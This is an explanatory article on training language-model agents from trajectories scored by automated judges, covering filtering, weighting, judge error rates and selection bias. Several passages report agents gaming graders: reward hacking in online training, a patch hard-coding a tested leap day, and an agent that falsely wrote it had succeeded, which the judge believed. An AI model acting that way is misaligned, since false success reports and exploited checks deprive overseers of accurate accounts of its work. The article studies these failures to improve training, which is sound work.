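# Training on judge-scored trajectories: filtering, weighting and binning by noisy quality scores

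## What is training on judge-scored trajectories?

Training on judge-scored trajectories is a way to improve a language-model agent using records of attempts at tasks. An agent here is a language model that works in steps. It writes some reasoning, runs a command or calls a tool, reads the output, and continues until it submits a result. Developers collect thousands of these attempts, score them with an automated grader, and use the scores to decide which attempts the next model trains on and how much weight each one gets. The main appeal is that nobody has to write demonstrations by hand. But the grader makes mistakes, so the training set includes some attempts that were scored wrongly.

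### One bug through the pipeline

Take a bug report: a date parser in a Python library crashes on 29 February. The agent receives the report and a copy of the code. It searches for the parser, edits a file, runs a script, reads the error, edits again and submits a patch. A *trajectory* is the full record of one such attempt, with its instructions, reasoning, actions, tool outputs and final result. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write it as

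$$\tau = (s, u, (a_0, o_0), (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T))$$

where $s$ is the system message (the standing instructions), $u$ the description of the task, $a_t$ what the agent wrote at step $t$, and $o_t$ what the environment returned.

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over what it does next. It samples from that distribution, so five runs on the same bug give five different trajectories. The pipeline starts by collecting these trajectories. Often a stronger model, the teacher, makes the attempts, and the policy only learns from them. A *judge*, an automated grader, then gives each trajectory a *score*. Suppose the five scores are 0.95, 0.80, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.10.

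Next the developer turns the scores into weights and trains. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in chosen examples. With a weight $w_i$ on trajectory $i$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid \tau_{i,<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$ and $\tau_{i,<t}$ is everything in the trajectory before step $t$. Tool outputs sit in the text that the model reads but add nothing to the loss, since the agent did not write them.

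As long as the weights are zero or positive, this loss does not penalize the policy for resembling a bad attempt. A rejected trajectory contributes nothing to the loss, and a poor trajectory with a small weight still trains the policy to imitate it, though less strongly.

To test how much selection matters, Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on recorded attempts at software tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Before training, the model resolved 7.0% of them (a figure from earlier work with the same setup). Training on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts raised this to 28.5%, while training on only the successful ones gave 30.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating the teacher at all, and removing the failed attempts added 2.4 points with half the data. These results cover one dataset and one student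 model, and the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

The loop can then repeat, with the new policy making the attempts. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated it on mathematics and programming problems, each time going back to the base model and fine-tuning it on the newest batch. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds. The loop does not need a language-model judge. In each round, *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) draws four new attempts per scenario and keeps only those that pass checks run by a program.

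### What the score should measure, and how it goes wrong

*True quality* is whatever the designer wanted the score to measure. Developers can learn it only through careful human checks or reliable tests, and it can differ from success. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, point out that an agent can succeed by finding a leaked answer, while a failed attempt may contain a sound diagnosis and a good recovery from an error. Their judge therefore scores the whole conversation without any success label, based on whether it has a coherent record, progress that responds to evidence, and multi-step work worth imitating.

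For the date parser, the obvious grader is a test suite: code that runs the patched function and compares the results with expected ones. Tests are exact about what they cover and blind to the rest. If the suite tries only one leap day, a patch that hard-codes that day passes. The problem is common enough to worry about. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a language-model judge rejected 30.0% of coding tasks as "too loose" even though their tests had already cleared an automatic validation step. (That verdict comes from a model too, so the figure is an estimate.)

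A trained reward model is a network fitted to earlier judgements or outcomes. The simplest kind, which *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls discriminative, reads one trajectory and outputs one number. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a coding pipeline that uses a surrogate reward model instead of running the tests. The pipeline first uses simple rules to discard attempts with timeouts or invalid tool calls, then keeps only trajectories with a predicted reward of 1 for training. This takes fewer resources than setting up a working software environment for each attempt, but the label is a prediction of correctness rather than a test result.

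A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions, usually including a rubric. In *MyPCBench* (2026), for example, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, each task has between 3 and 13 written criteria. The judge runs once per criterion over the full trajectory, including screenshots, and returns success or failure. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked as successes. If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the judge marks the first and last as successes, the agent scores 0.7.

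A score of 0.7 from that rubric means the work met 70% of the criteria by weight, not that it has a 70% chance of being correct. Other judges use different scales. Wang and colleagues have three models grade each trajectory from 1 to 5, take the median, and order a further review when the grades differ by two or more points.

A keep-or-drop decision based on a score can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a bad trajectory that the judge accepts, like the hard-coded leap day. A *false negative* is a good trajectory that the judge rejects, perhaps because the agent fixed the parser in a way the rubric's writer had not thought of. Judges make both kinds of error, and the error rates can be high. For example, the critic model that Slinko and colleagues used on individual steps caught only 28% of the steps that human labellers had marked harmful.

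Judge errors can also be random or systematic. *Random error* is unrelated to a trajectory's features once its true quality is fixed. For example, the judge may misread an occasional log, affecting good and bad attempts of every style equally. *Systematic error* is correlated with a feature that the policy may learn to produce or avoid. If the judge adds a tenth of a point whenever the agent ends with a confident summary, such summaries will be overrepresented among high-scoring trajectories, and a policy that imitates those trajectories will write more of them. Repeatability does not show which kind of error is present, because a judge that gives a trajectory the same wrong score every time may still be making random errors across the dataset.

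### Three uses of the same five scores

*Threshold filtering* trains only on trajectories whose score reaches a set value and weights them equally. *Continuous weighting* multiplies each trajectory's loss by a smooth function of its score, the simplest being the score itself. A *quality bin* is a range of scores that the developer treats as one grade. Bins set weights here, but they can also serve as labels or rewards. For the five attempts at the date parser, suppose the threshold is 0.79 and the bins give a weight of 1 to scores of at least 0.70, 0.5 to scores from 0.30 up to 0.70, and 0 to lower scores. The percentages are rounded shares of the total weight.

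| Judge's score | Threshold at 0.79 | Proportional to score | Three bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 (50%) | 0.95 (31%) | 1 (29%) |
| 0.80 | 1 (50%) | 0.80 (26%) | 1 (29%) |
| 0.78 | 0 (0%) | 0.78 (26%) | 1 (29%) |
| 0.40 | 0 (0%) | 0.40 (13%) | 0.5 (14%) |
| 0.10 | 0 (0%) | 0.10 (3%) | 0 (0%) |

The attempts in the middle rows scored 0.80 and 0.78. Under the threshold, the 0.80 attempt supplies half of the training weight and the 0.78 attempt supplies none, while proportional weights treat them almost equally. If the judge graded the batch again and these two scores swapped, the threshold would replace half the training set, but the proportional weights would barely change.

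Proportional weighting is steadier, but it also trains the policy on the lowest-scoring attempts. The attempts at 0.40 and 0.10 together get about a sixth of the weight, and if the judge is right about them, that share of the training teaches the policy to write patches that do not work. The bins drop the worst attempt and give the attempts at 0.80 and 0.78 the same weight, but two attempts with similar scores can still fall on either side of a bin edge. Attempts at 0.71 and 0.69, for example, would get weights of 1 and 0.5. A threshold is the two-bin case, with weights of 0 and 1.

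### Fixed datasets and online reinforcement learning

The pipeline so far is *offline* because the judge scored existing trajectories before training, and training does not change them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes the distinction between offline and online for preference feedback. Offline data all come from the starting policy, while online data at round $t$ come from the policy that the previous rounds produced.

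OpenPipe's *RULER* is a prompted judge for the online setting. It compares a group of trajectories for the same task, ideally four to eight, and scores each from 0 to 1. The scores serve directly as rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Attempts below the average get a negative signal, which SFT with positive weights never gives. GRPO normalises the scores within each group, which removes their overall level but keeps their relative spacing, so 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 train the policy differently from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. OpenPipe's claim that only the relative ranking matters is therefore slightly too strong.

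A policy trained on a fixed dataset can imitate only the judge's false positives already in that dataset. In online training, the judge scores each new policy's output, so any habit that raises the score becomes more frequent in the next batch and is rewarded again. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) found that an online algorithm for machine translation quickly learned to exploit two automatic quality metrics, and the translations could get worse as the reward went up. They describe offline methods as less prone to this problem, though limited by the quality of the dataset. An offline pipeline that repeats falls somewhere between the two, because in each new round the judge scores output that its earlier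 scores have already shaped.

There is also a practical reason to train agents offline. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) warned in *Agent Q* that collecting data online with agents that use real websites can be costly or dangerous when a mistake might involve a bank transfer. Many experiments on noisy rewards, however, use online reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, and their results may not carry over to SFT on a fixed, scored set.

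### From answer keys to judges

The method grew out of expert iteration, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a fast learner repeatedly imitates a slower, stronger search procedure. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to language models in *STaR*. They had the model generate a chain of reasoning for each question, fine-tuned the original model on the chains that reached the correct answer, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. They noted that the filter acts as a reward of 1 or 0. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the answer and had it generate reasoning that led there. Singh and colleagues later found that this produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

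In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called a single pass of this kind *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. They sampled 100 solutions per school mathematics question and kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. For a 7-billion-parameter model, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, but only about 5 of those had distinct equation lists. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. ReST, which appeared the same month, scored samples with a learned reward model instead of an answer key and kept those above a threshold that rose in steps to as high as 0.99.

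Slinko and colleagues call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists language-model judges among the usual filters, alongside fixed rules, structural scores and a model's scoring of its own work. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a critic model grades reasoning traces for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image, and the pipeline rejects the weak ones. In *EvoCUA* (2026), a judge masks redundant steps in successful trajectories so that the policy does not learn them.

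The share of trajectories these pipelines keep varies widely. *Marathoner* (2026) ran a teacher model through three agent programs on 53,000 tasks and kept the 40,820 trajectories that succeeded, roughly a quarter if each program tried each task once. Zou and colleagues collected two trajectories for each of 1,535 tasks and kept 2,852, or 93%. Differences in tasks and teachers contribute to the gap, but part of it must come from the filtering criteria, since *Marathoner* selected trajectories that succeeded while Zou and colleagues used a judge to select those worth learning from.

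## How accurate are the scores that language-model judges give to trajectories?

The most accurate judges tested by mid-2026 match careful human verdicts about 90% of the time on an ordinary mix of computer-use tasks, and about 70% of the time on difficult cases. Cheaper judges do much worse, mostly because they accept failed attempts. A developer who plans to train on the scores also needs to know how many bad trajectories pass a given threshold and whether that number will stay the same for the next policy.

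### Why trajectories are harder to judge than short answers

To grade an attempt at the date parser, a judge has to read dozens of steps and work out whether the code now handles 29 February, whereas a short mathematics answer can be compared with an answer key. Judges become less accurate as trajectories get longer. Wang and colleagues gave judges two trajectories for the same task and asked which was better, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Part of the drop probably comes from reading two trajectories at once, since reward models that scored trajectories one at a time declined more gradually.

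The record is also incomplete. A screenshot of an editor does not show what is on disk. If the agent edits the parser again after its last test run, nothing in the trajectory shows whether the final version works, and a judge that only reads the record cannot run the tests.

The judge has the agent's own account, which can be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the attempt as successful. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart. The judge counted this as a purchase.

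Long tasks leave more room for this kind of partial success. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer workflows, uses about 27 checkpoints per task, because pass/fail scoring would give the same score to an agent that made no progress and one that missed only a final verification step.

### Measurements on whole trajectories

In *AgentRewardBench*, six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from four models on five web benchmarks. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed on whether it succeeded 89.3% of the time. Of the 12 judges tested, a prompted GPT-4o had the highest *precision*, the share of accepted trajectories that really are good, at 69.8%. It accepted 83.1% of the good trajectories. Its precision was 94.6% on a small set of basic office tasks and 63.0% on a set of more complex ones.

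The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the good attempts. For example, a rule that requires the answer to match a national park's name exactly rejects an answer that gives the right name in a full sentence.

Those judges date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges, many of them newer, on 1,019 attempts at web, mobile, Windows and Ubuntu tasks. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 43% of the attempts succeeded. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, plus the last five screenshots, and returned success or failure. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's separate figures for successful and failed attempts.

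| Judge | Accuracy | Bad attempts accepted | Good attempts rejected | Bad attempts accepted, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 12.1% | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% |

Most of the 27 judges are lenient. Across all of them, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one, and about two thirds of all errors are incomplete tasks accepted as finished. The human labellers' strict standard may explain some of this, because they failed even correct answers if the agent had not obtained or verified them through the environment. However, the judges' instructions contained the same rule.

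The hard subset has 284 attempts, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed on, and 70% of them are failures. The best judge was right on 69.7%, about what always answering "fail" would score, and the average judge was right on 52%. *Balanced accuracy*, the mean of the accuracy on good attempts and the accuracy on bad ones, is a fairer measure here because any constant answer scores 50%. The best judge also gets 69.7% on this measure, but 13 of the 27 judges score below 60%, so "near chance" fairly describes about half of them. The subset is a stress test, so its error rates should not be read as typical.

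Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of tool-use trajectories. The best judge picked the better trajectory 69.96% of the time, averaged over seven categories. No judge was best in every category. On requests that the agent should refuse, general-purpose judges' accuracy ranged from 40.7% to 84.8%. The pairs deliberately include near misses, so accuracy on randomly drawn pairs would probably be higher.

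A panel of models produced the reference labels in Plan-RewardBench. Two people independently checked 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86). Their agreement suggests that the preferences are clear to humans, but it doesn't measure how often the panel was wrong.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that scores every step of a trajectory against a detailed rubric for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. When four models re-graded identical trajectories, the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.81, and the highest was 0.871, between two Gemini models. The main grader's scores had a correlation of 0.912 with averaged human scores.

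Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores depend much more on the rubric than on the choice of judge. The comparison with human scores supports this better than the agreement between judges does, because judges with the same bias would also agree. Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to get the same hard trajectories wrong. A judge can also match people closely on the quality of the work and still be poor at detecting correct results, since ClawTrack's process score has a correlation of only 0.466 with task success.

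### Four faults of a score

A numerical score can go wrong in four ways, which a simple model keeps apart:

$$s_i = R\big(q_i + b + h(x_i) + \varepsilon_i\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of trajectory $i$ on the judge's scale, $b$ is an offset that is the same for every trajectory, $h(x_i)$ is the effect of irrelevant features $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random term that changes with each grading. $R$ rounds the result to the grades that the judge uses. The equation simplifies how real judges behave, but each term needs a different test.

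*Random variation between gradings* ($\varepsilon_i$) shows up when the same judge grades the same trajectory twice. When Sun and colleagues did this with some randomness in the judge's sampling, 6–9% of the verdicts flipped. At that rate, 600 to 900 labels would change in a dataset of 10,000 trajectories, though overall accuracy would barely move. Turning the randomness off makes a label repeatable, but small changes to the screenshots still flipped 5–7% of verdicts while hardly affecting accuracy.

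*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) measured the consistency of numerical scores over three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. An evaluator with fixed, general criteria averaged 0.63, and the best version with a rubric written for the type of task averaged 0.84. The judges were from the GPT-4o generation, so these values may be out of date, but the gap suggests that vague criteria cause a good part of the variation.

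A *constant offset* ($b$) makes a judge equally lenient or strict on every trajectory. It doesn't matter if the developer keeps the top 20% of trajectories, because the order stays the same, but with a fixed threshold it changes which trajectories are kept. The leniency that Sun and colleagues found is only partly a constant offset, so subtracting a constant would not fully correct it. Qwen3-VL-30B accepts 54% of all bad attempts but nearly every bad attempt in the hard subset, where the records of failed attempts look like those of finished tasks.

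*Dependence on irrelevant features* ($h(x_i)$), such as length or confident wording, makes errors systematic. Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. Judges also rewarded agents for retrying after an error, even when they repeated the exact call that had just failed.

The agent's own text also has a large effect. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the judge's input, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Accuracy also fell by 7.2 points, so much of the judge's reliance on this text is legitimate. A cleaner test would keep the actions and tool outputs fixed, rewrite only the agent's closing message, and check whether the score changes.

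A *coarse or compressed scale* ($R$) gives most trajectories the same number. Sun and colleagues asked judges to grade successful attempts on how well the actions matched the user's intent. The judges gave the top rating almost regardless of the attempt. The best judge's accuracy, averaged over the two levels that the human labels used, was 58.7%, and giving every attempt the same level would score 50%. If four fifths of a dataset gets 5 out of 5, a developer cannot use the scores to pick out the best tenth.

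Sun and colleagues argue that judges can rank attempts better than they can grade them. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on the ranking measure and 63.5% on the grading measure, and the two measures have different chance levels.

Averaging can also hide a low score. In an example from Ding, a trajectory gets 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted average is 3.8, which passes a threshold of 3.5 despite the failed reasoning.

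### Why agreement with humans does not give the false-positive rate

Let $p$ be the share of trajectories that are good, FPR the false-positive rate (the share of bad trajectories that the judge accepts) and FNR the false-negative rate (the share of good ones it rejects). Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

Many combinations of the two error rates give the same accuracy. In *OSReward*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 have accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but Sonnet accepts 19.7% of bad trajectories and GPT-5 accepts 12.1%. GPT-5 would be the better choice for a developer who wants a clean training set, and Sonnet for one who wants to keep as many good trajectories as possible.

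Precision is closer to what a developer needs, since it describes the trajectories that end up in the training set:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Precision, the share of trajectories accepted for training that are good, depends heavily on $p$, the share of all attempts that are good. With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates and $p$ at 43%, precision is about 86%. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten and the error rates stay the same, precision falls to 48%.

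For the same reason, precision cannot substitute for the false-positive rate. A precision of 70% means that 30% of accepted trajectories are wrongly marked as successful, although Lù and colleagues describe this as 30% of trajectories. Their GPT-4o judge accepts 83.1% of good attempts. At 70% precision, that implies a false-positive rate of about 15% if 30% of attempts are good, and about 36% if half are.

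Correlation is even less informative because it ignores offsets. If a second judge scored each of the five date-parser attempts 0.05 lower than the original judge did, the correlation between the judges would be exactly 1. But at a threshold of 0.79, the original judge would accept two attempts, scored 0.95 and 0.80, while the second would score them 0.90 and 0.75 and accept only one.

The same thing could easily happen in *ClawTrack*, where an attempt needs a process score of at least 0.60 to pass. In the main comparison of 20 models, 15 have an average process score between 0.55 and 0.65. A judge that scored every attempt 0.05 lower could correlate perfectly with the current one but would probably fail many more attempts. A judge can also get a high correlation over the whole range largely by telling terrible attempts from excellent ones, while pass/fail decisions depend on how it scores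 attempts near the threshold.

The direct way to measure the false-positive rate is to fix the threshold and have people check random samples from both sides of it. Checking only accepted trajectories gives the precision, but the false-positive rate also requires an estimate of how many bad trajectories the judge rejected. Small samples leave wide margins of error. If 20 of 100 sampled accepted trajectories are bad, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

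### When the judged policy changes

A judge's error rates depend on the test set as well as the judge. *CUARewardBench* (2025), another benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, leaves out attempts at tasks that no agent solved and at tasks that eight or more of its ten agent configurations solved. A developer's own dataset may contain many attempts of both kinds, and the mix of attempts changes when the policy changes.

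*AgentRewardBench* shows that a judge's error can depend heavily on which agent it scores. On the WebArena tasks, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rate of Llama 3.3 by 5 percentage points, GPT-4o by 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 9 and Qwen2.5-VL by 19. It put Qwen2.5-VL slightly ahead of GPT-4o (52.6% against 50.0%), while the experts put it well behind (33.3% against 42.3%). With at most 100 tasks per agent, the smaller differences could be noise, but 19 points is hard to explain that way. The overestimate does not simply grow with the agent's ability, since the experts rated Claude the most successful of the four. A developer who measured this judge's error only on Llama's attempts would have learned little about its error on Qwen's.

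There is some evidence that stronger models are harder to judge. The survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, covers 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for short answers in mathematics and code. In one of them, a judge without access to a reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger models. This is probably because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their wrong answers look more convincing. The hard subset of *OSReward* offers similar evidence for trajectories, because judges do worst there on failures that read like successes.

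The false-negative rate can also shift. In the same study, the judge rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. If that pattern holds for trajectories, when a new policy starts solving harder tasks, the filter will discard many of its most useful successes.

A judge's test accuracy may not hold when a policy is trained against it, because the new policy may produce kinds of output that were rare or absent in the test set. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges accept responses with almost no content, a weakness that a benchmark of ordinary attempts would not reveal. They also cite a reward model for individual reasoning steps that lost accuracy during online reinforcement learning. They suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often a policy finds errors it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured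 this directly during training. An offline pipeline that repeats judging and training faces the same risk, so people have to check a fresh sample of the judge's verdicts in every round.

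## What does a score threshold do to the training set?

A score threshold removes trajectories the judge scores below it and keeps the rest in the same relative proportions. A policy that imitated the kept set perfectly would act as the old policy does in its accepted attempts, including those the judge accepted by mistake. We can use this to work out how many bad trajectories end up in the training set, how far the new policy moves from the old one, and which tasks it trains on most.

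### Filtering as conditioning on acceptance

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)$ be the probability that the model making the attempts produces trajectory $\tau$ on task $x$, and let $a(\tau)$ be the probability that the judge accepts $\tau$. If the judge always gives a trajectory the same score, $a$ is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. If its scores vary between gradings, $a$ can lie anywhere in between. Among the accepted trajectories, $\tau$ appears with probability

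$$q(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, a(\tau)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)\, a(\tau)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the acceptance rate, the share of attempts at task $x$ that the judge accepts.

SFT with equal weights minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ over the accepted trajectories. That average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

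$H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which doesn't depend on the policy. The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(q/\pi_\theta)$ over draws from $q$. It measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Training therefore reaches its minimum at $\pi_\theta = q$, so the new policy is proportional to the old policy times the probability of acceptance. (Tool outputs don't disturb the argument, because their probabilities come from the environment and not from the policy.)

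*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result, that SFT on positively rewarded trajectories fits a distribution proportional to the data-generating policy times the reward. A threshold is the case where the reward is 1 or 0. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) use the same step to study models that retrain on selected samples of their own output. Repeated rounds compound the effect. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), $t$ rounds of selection from very large batches amount to maximising the reward with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$.

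The filter looks only at whole trajectories, but it changes individual steps too. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) treats the training set as pairs of a history $h$ and the agent's next response $y$. Bayes' rule then gives, for a single step,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid h) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)\,\frac{P(\text{accept} \mid h, y)}{P(\text{accept} \mid h)}$$

Suppose the agent begins half of its attempts at the date parser by reproducing the crash. If the judge accepts 60% of those attempts and 20% of the others, 40% pass overall. The new policy then reproduces the crash first in 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 75% of its attempts, even though nobody labeled that step as useful. A habit with no effect on acceptance, such as printing the same file twice, stays as common as it was.

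If a stronger teacher made the attempts, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the teacher's distribution, and the formula doesn't include the student's earlier behaviour. In practice, though, fine-tuning makes only a few passes over a limited number of examples, so the student ends up somewhere between its old behaviour and the accepted set.

In practice, adding successful trajectories can also lower a model's success rate. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful teacher trajectories, and it resolved 15.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real bug reports. They then collected 868 successful attempts by the fine-tuned model and trained the base model on both sets together. This model resolved 8.7%, although every added trajectory had passed its tests. A model that imitated the successes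 perfectly would not get worse on the training tasks. The formula describes the behaviour that the loss favours, but a given training run may not reach it or may not generalise to new tasks.

### The same judge gives dirtier data on harder tasks

Under perfect imitation, the new policy's success rate on a task equals the judge's precision on it. Written as odds, with $p$ again the share of attempts that are good, Bayes' rule separates the difficulty of the task from the judge's error rates:

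$$\frac{\text{good accepted}}{\text{bad accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The judge contributes only the last factor. A judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones multiplies the odds that an attempt is good by 4.5, however hard the task is. The table illustrates this for 1,000 attempts, with invented error rates.

| Good attempts | Bad ones accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Share of training set that is good |
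|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 10% | 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 30% | 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Filtering helps in every row. But with the same judge accuracy, one in three accepted trajectories is bad when 30% of attempts succeed, and two in three are bad when 10% do. To make the data from the harder tasks as clean as the data from the easier ones, the developer would have to cut the judge's false-positive rate from 20% to about 5%. If no attempt succeeds, everything the judge accepts is a false positive.

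Lowering the judge's false-positive rate also makes the training set cleaner than accepting more of the good attempts does. In the 30% case, a judge that accepted every good attempt instead of 90% of them would raise the good share only from 66% to 68%. Halving the false-positive rate to 10% would raise it to 79%.

Assuming constant error rates probably overstates the judge's accuracy, since evidence from *OSReward* and from mathematics suggests that both rates rise on hard tasks. That would lower the good share further.

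A developer can apply two filters in series, which multiplies their acceptance probabilities. *Meta-Task* (2026) uses execution tests followed by a language-model judge. Training on the 3,221 trajectories that passed both filters produced a better agent than training on the 5,004 filtered only by the tests. The judge removed successful attempts that took shortcuts or were too short to teach much, so it applied a stricter definition of "good" as well as catching errors.

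### Why the selected scores are too high

A graded score can also mislead a developer who takes the kept trajectories' scores at face value. Suppose an idealised judge gives each trajectory a score $s = q + \varepsilon$, where the true quality $q$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. The developer keeps the top 10% of trajectories, those scoring above 1.81.

The kept trajectories have a mean score of 2.48, twice their mean true quality of 1.24. Selecting the top tenth with an error-free score would have given a mean quality of 1.755, so the errors removed about 30% of the possible gain.

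This happens although the judge has no bias over the whole pool. A trajectory can get a very high score because it is very good or because the error happened to be in its favour, and the top tenth collects both kinds. The errors average zero in the pool and +1.24 among the kept trajectories. For normal distributions, the expected quality at a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, s$$

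where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of quality and error (and both average zero). They are equal here, so the best guess at a trajectory's quality is half its score. Statisticians know the effect as regression to the mean, and economists call its version in auctions the winner's curse. Only about 47% of the kept trajectories belong to the true best tenth.

Keeping the top 1% instead raises the mean score to 3.77 and the mean quality to 1.88, but the overestimate also grows, from 1.24 to 1.88. The mean score of a filtered set is therefore a poor measure of its quality, and comparing mean scores across thresholds overstates how much a stricter threshold improves quality. Even with higher-quality data, the agent may not improve, because only a tenth as much data is left.

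Grading the kept trajectories again can expose part of the overestimate. If the judge's errors are independent between gradings, the new scores will average 1.24. If the judge repeats the same error on each trajectory, they will average 2.48 again, and only a human check or a different kind of test will reveal the overestimate.

### Absolute cutoffs, top percentages and the best of N

An *absolute threshold*, like the 0.79 for the date parser, suits scores with a fixed meaning, such as "passes all the tests". The size of the training set then depends on the policy and the tasks. If every attempt is poor, the set can be empty, which is sometimes the right outcome.

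Scores from a reward model have no such fixed meaning. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, filtered chat responses by setting the loss to $-\log \pi_\theta$ for those scoring above a threshold and to zero for the rest. Because their reward model's outputs had no predefined range, they subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, then set the threshold at 0. This cutoff is relative, since it keeps the responses that score above the average of the current pool.

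Keeping a *top percentage* of trajectories makes the cutoff fully relative. The developer knows the size of the training set in advance, and a constant offset in the scores doesn't change which trajectories are kept. But the top 20% of a terrible pool may also be terrible.

*Best-of-N selection* samples N attempts at each task and keeps the highest-scoring one. It compares attempts only within the same task, so a task that the judge scores too generously still contributes only one attempt to the training set. But it keeps an attempt even when all N failed.

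The three methods also differ in how far they move the policy. Take a single task and a judge that always gives a trajectory the same score. A threshold that accepts a share $Z$ of the attempts multiplies the probability of each accepted one by $1/Z$, so the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is $\log(1/Z)$. For best-of-N, rank the attempts by score and let $u$ be an attempt's percentile as a number between 0 and 1. Under the old policy $u$ is uniform. The highest of N draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, which gives

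$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The table applies both formulas and adds the mean true quality under the idealised judge of equal signal and noise.

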